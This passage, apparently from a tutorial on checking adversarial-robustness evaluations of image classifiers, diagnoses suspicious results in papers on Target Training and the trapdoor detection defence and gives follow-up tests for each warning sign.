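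This check also matters for attacks that a tester uses as a control. ZOO estimates gradients from a classifier's outputs, so it can reveal gradient masking. Lindqvist cites resistance to ZOO as evidence that the proposed defence, Target Training, does not mask gradients. But ZOO left the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier at 81.5% accuracy, so its failure against the defended one is very weak evidence.

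To find the fault, a tester can track the target class's logit at each step of the attack on a few images. If it never rises, the code may be using the wrong label or the wrong sign. If it rises but never becomes the largest, the attack may need more steps or a different step size. Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing only the security components from a defended model and attacking what is left, because other changes to the network can accidentally make an attack fail.

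### 2. Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images

Lindqvist's undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scored 85.7% under targeted CW with κ = 40, which is 1.4 points above its clean accuracy. On 10,000 test images, the attack must have corrected about 140 more predictions than it made wrong.

A tester should check that both scores come from the same network and images before attributing an odd result to the attack. Lindqvist points out that Target Training's 86.6% under DeepFool exceeds the usual 84.3%, but 84.3% is the undefended network's score. The defended network scored 86.7% on clean images, slightly higher than its score under DeepFool, as expected. Its 89.0% under ZOO in the 2020 paper exceeds 86.7%, but that score comes from only 200 images, and its 95% interval of 83.9% to 92.6% includes 86.7%.

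Another cause is label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio discovered when they trained Inception v3 on adversarial examples (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016). FGSM uses the correct label to decide how to change each pixel, and it does so in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise these changes and work out the label from them.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for two networks, each tested with the same one-step attack it was trained on. The second network's attack moves the image towards the least likely class and does not use the correct label.

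| Attack | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Label leaking can also occur when the totals look normal. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. By this definition, an older adversarially trained MNIST classifier leaked 79 labels out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused many more than 79 errors.

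Kurakin and colleagues recommend giving one-step attacks the predicted label instead of the correct one. That may not be enough, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not receive the true labels. An iterative attack is a safer test because Kurakin and colleagues found that it removed label leaking, and it also exposes networks that resist only one-step attacks. At 16/255, a network trained on the least-likely-class attack had 73.9% accuracy under the one-step version and 1.5% under the iterative version.

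### 3. Untargeted accuracy is higher than targeted accuracy

If both attacks include the whole system and have the same budget, this result means the untargeted attack missed errors. Kurakin and colleagues give an example on an ordinary Inception v3 with no filter. They ran BIM with both goals on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using the same step size and number of steps.

| Budget | Untargeted accuracy | Accuracy, least likely target |
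|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

At 16/255, the targeted attack proves that the true untargeted accuracy is at most 0.7%. The measured untargeted accuracy is 25.9%, so the untargeted attack missed errors that account for at least 25.2 percentage points.

Top-five accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones, is a clue to the cause. It was 28.8% at this budget, so the correct class ranked second to fifth on only 2.9% of images. On nearly all the others, the attack had either pushed the correct class out of the top five or failed to move it from first place. This may be because the gradient vanished on the network's most confident predictions, so the attack made no progress on them.

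The quickest correction is to count the errors caused by the targeted attack in the untargeted score as well. The tester should then rerun the untargeted attack with several random starts and a loss based on logits, or with one run per wrong class. Carlini and colleagues note that many untargeted attacks lower confidence in the correct class, while targeted ones raise confidence in another. These goals differ, so one attack can work where the other fails.

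A large gap in the expected direction can also mislead. Lindqvist's two CW scores have such a gap, and only the first check reveals the failed attack.

### 4. Accuracy does not fall to zero as the budget grows

A larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. With no limit, the attacker can replace the photo with one from another class, so untargeted accuracy should reach 0% and targeted success 100%. Distances between images in the dataset can also show that a claimed robust distance is too large. On MNIST, for example, Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9.

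In an appendix to Lindqvist's 2020 paper, two defenses have higher accuracy under a larger attack budget than under a smaller one. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 71.8% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, but only 42.1% with a budget of 0.01. Target Training scored 72.1% and 40.8% at the same budgets. An attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 0.3 could submit the images made with 0.01, so the true accuracies at 0.3 are no higher than 42.1% and 40.8%.

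Lindqvist had trained both networks on FGSM images with the larger budget, so label leaking is a plausible cause. It is hard to see how else they could score over 70% at 0.3, since Carlini and colleagues say noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. PGD reduced the same networks to 1.2% and 17.2%.

If accuracy rises as the attack budget grows, the tester should start the larger-budget attack from the images found with the smaller budget. If accuracy levels off above zero, doubling the number of steps shows whether the attack stopped too early. An attack without gradients, or even a random search, can then test for gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If these changes cause errors that the gradient-based attack missed, that attack needs fixing.

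### 5. One kind of attack fails and another succeeds

A defence may divert a particular kind of attack without making the classifier more robust. Target Training is an example. It gives a ten-class network 20 labels, so that each class has an original and a copy. The network trains on every image twice, once with each label. When it classifies an image, it adds the two probabilities together:

s_k = p_k + p_(k+10)

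The final answer is the class with the highest sum s_k. In an example from Lindqvist's 2020 paper, the network gave a cat photo a probability of 0.602 for "cat" and 0.398 for its copy. After an untargeted CW attack with κ = 0, the probabilities were 0.470 and 0.528. The copy now had the higher probability, so the attack had succeeded by its own measure. But the two probabilities still added up to 0.998, so the final answer remained "cat".

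DeepFool should be easy to divert in this way because it moves to the nearest decision boundary, which here usually separates a label from its copy. Accuracy was 86.6% under DeepFool and 7.1% under PGD. These scores come from different networks, since Lindqvist trained a separate one on PGD images. Even so, 7.1% is below the undefended network's 10.9% under PGD.

Lindqvist's 2021 paper also includes an "adaptive" attack, which removes the layer that adds the probabilities, attacks the 20 labels and then tests the resulting images on the full classifier. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack with the main results.

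| Untargeted attack | Main test | "Adaptive" test on 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| CW L2, κ = 0 | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| CW L2, κ = 40 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| FGSM | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| CW L∞, κ = 0 | 21.3% | 84.2% |
| PGD | 7.1% | 76.3% |

Lindqvist concludes that the defence withstands the adaptive attack. But under PGD, the adaptive attack left accuracy 69 points higher than the main attack did. Removing the final layer weakens the attack, because the attack can then stop at the harmless copy.

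The matching scores in the first three rows are suspicious too. An attack on the summed probabilities should not stop at the copy, because moving there does not change the answer. All three attacks came from CleverHans, so perhaps they never used the final layer in the main test either. The L∞ version of CW, from IBM's toolbox, also searches for a small change, yet it reduced accuracy to 21.3%, slightly below the undefended network's 23.6%. FGSM, also from IBM's toolbox, does not fit this explanation, though label leaking could account for its high scores.

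The next test is to rerun DeepFool and CW on the ten sums. For an untargeted attack, a suitable loss to maximise is

(max s_k over all k ≠ y) − s_y

which gives no credit for reaching the copy. More steps with the wrong goal do not help. In the 2020 paper, raising the number of CW iterations from 1,000 to 100,000 increased accuracy from 85.6% to 86.2%.

### Target Training under targeted attacks

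A targeted attack should be harder to divert because a copy of the correct class does not count as the target. The 2020 paper excludes targeted attacks from its threat model, but their successes still count against its accuracy claims. An appendix to the 2021 paper gives these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Targeted attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Target Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW L2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
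| CW L2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| CW L∞, κ = 0 | 72.7% | 50.1% | 69.0% |
| FGSM | 46.4% | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 44.9% | 34.5% | 21.4% |

We cannot judge the defences from the first two rows, because those attacks failed on the undefended network. PGD is the only iterative attack here that seriously lowered that network's score, and it lowered Target Training's score even further, to 23.5 points below the undefended network's.

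The adversarially trained network's 34.5% also looks inconsistent with its 76.2% under untargeted PGD. The third check would rule out this pair of scores if they came from one network, but they may come from two. Target Training's 84.4% under targeted CW with κ = 40 is well above the 77.7% clean accuracy of the network trained on untargeted CW images, which suggests that Lindqvist retrained the networks for the targeted tests. The appendix doesn't include the clean accuracies of the networks used in those tests or the targeted success rates, which would help settle this.

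### Decoys for targeted attacks

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed a defence that plants decoys for targeted attacks. They train the network to give label t to any image containing a faint pattern, called a trapdoor. An attack aimed at t should then find a change with much the same effect as the trapdoor. The defender records the average neuron activations that the trapdoor produces, called its signature, and rejects any image whose activations are too similar to it.

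With a trapdoor for every label, the defence detected at least 94% of attacked images while rejecting 5% of clean ones. This held for six attacks on four datasets, including one with 1,283 faces. Raising κ in the CW attack, which helped the attacker in the filter tests, did not help here because more confident attacks followed the trapdoors more closely.

All six attacks were targeted. If a trapdoor protects only one label, an untargeted attack can end up at another label that has no decoy. Protecting every label prevents this, but the attacks in these tests were still not designed to avoid the decoys.

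*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack that accepts any wrong label and also minimises similarity to the signature the defence uses for detection. While the label is still correct, the attack pushes the image towards an error in a direction chosen to avoid increasing that similarity. Once the label is wrong, it works only on evading detection. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the base version of the defence detected none of the attacked images, even when it was allowed to reject 10% of clean ones. An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by averaging the activations from ordinary attacks.

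An earlier version of the attack used the same loss the designers had tried, and it also defeated the detector. Carlini could not explain why the designers' attempt had failed.

Shan and colleagues included two of Carlini's attacks in their final paper. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time. When the defence compared only a random 5% of the neurons, the success rate fell to about 40%. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later tested a version with random neuron sampling, using targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The defence's designers confirmed that the resulting images evaded detection.

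### From pattern to diagnosis

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended model keeps most of its accuracy | Wrong labels, wrong sign or poor settings in the attack | Follow the target's logit on a few images; try another implementation |
| Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy | Mismatched networks or images, label leaking or a failed attack | Match the baseline, then run an iterative attack |
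| Untargeted accuracy exceeds targeted accuracy at the same budget, with the whole system attacked | The untargeted attack missed errors | Add the targeted errors to the score; change the loss; run one attack per wrong class |
| Accuracy rises with the budget | The attack overshoots, or the network recognises its pattern | Start from the images found with smaller budgets; use an iterative attack |
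| Accuracy levels off above zero | Too few steps or gradient masking | Double the steps; try attacks without gradients |
| An adaptive attack does less damage than an ordinary one | The adaptive attack has the wrong goal or a poor gradient | Attack the final output, after every filter and merging step |
| One kind of attack fails and another succeeds | A decoy, or training that resists only one attack | Give no credit for reaching the decoy; use attacks absent from training |
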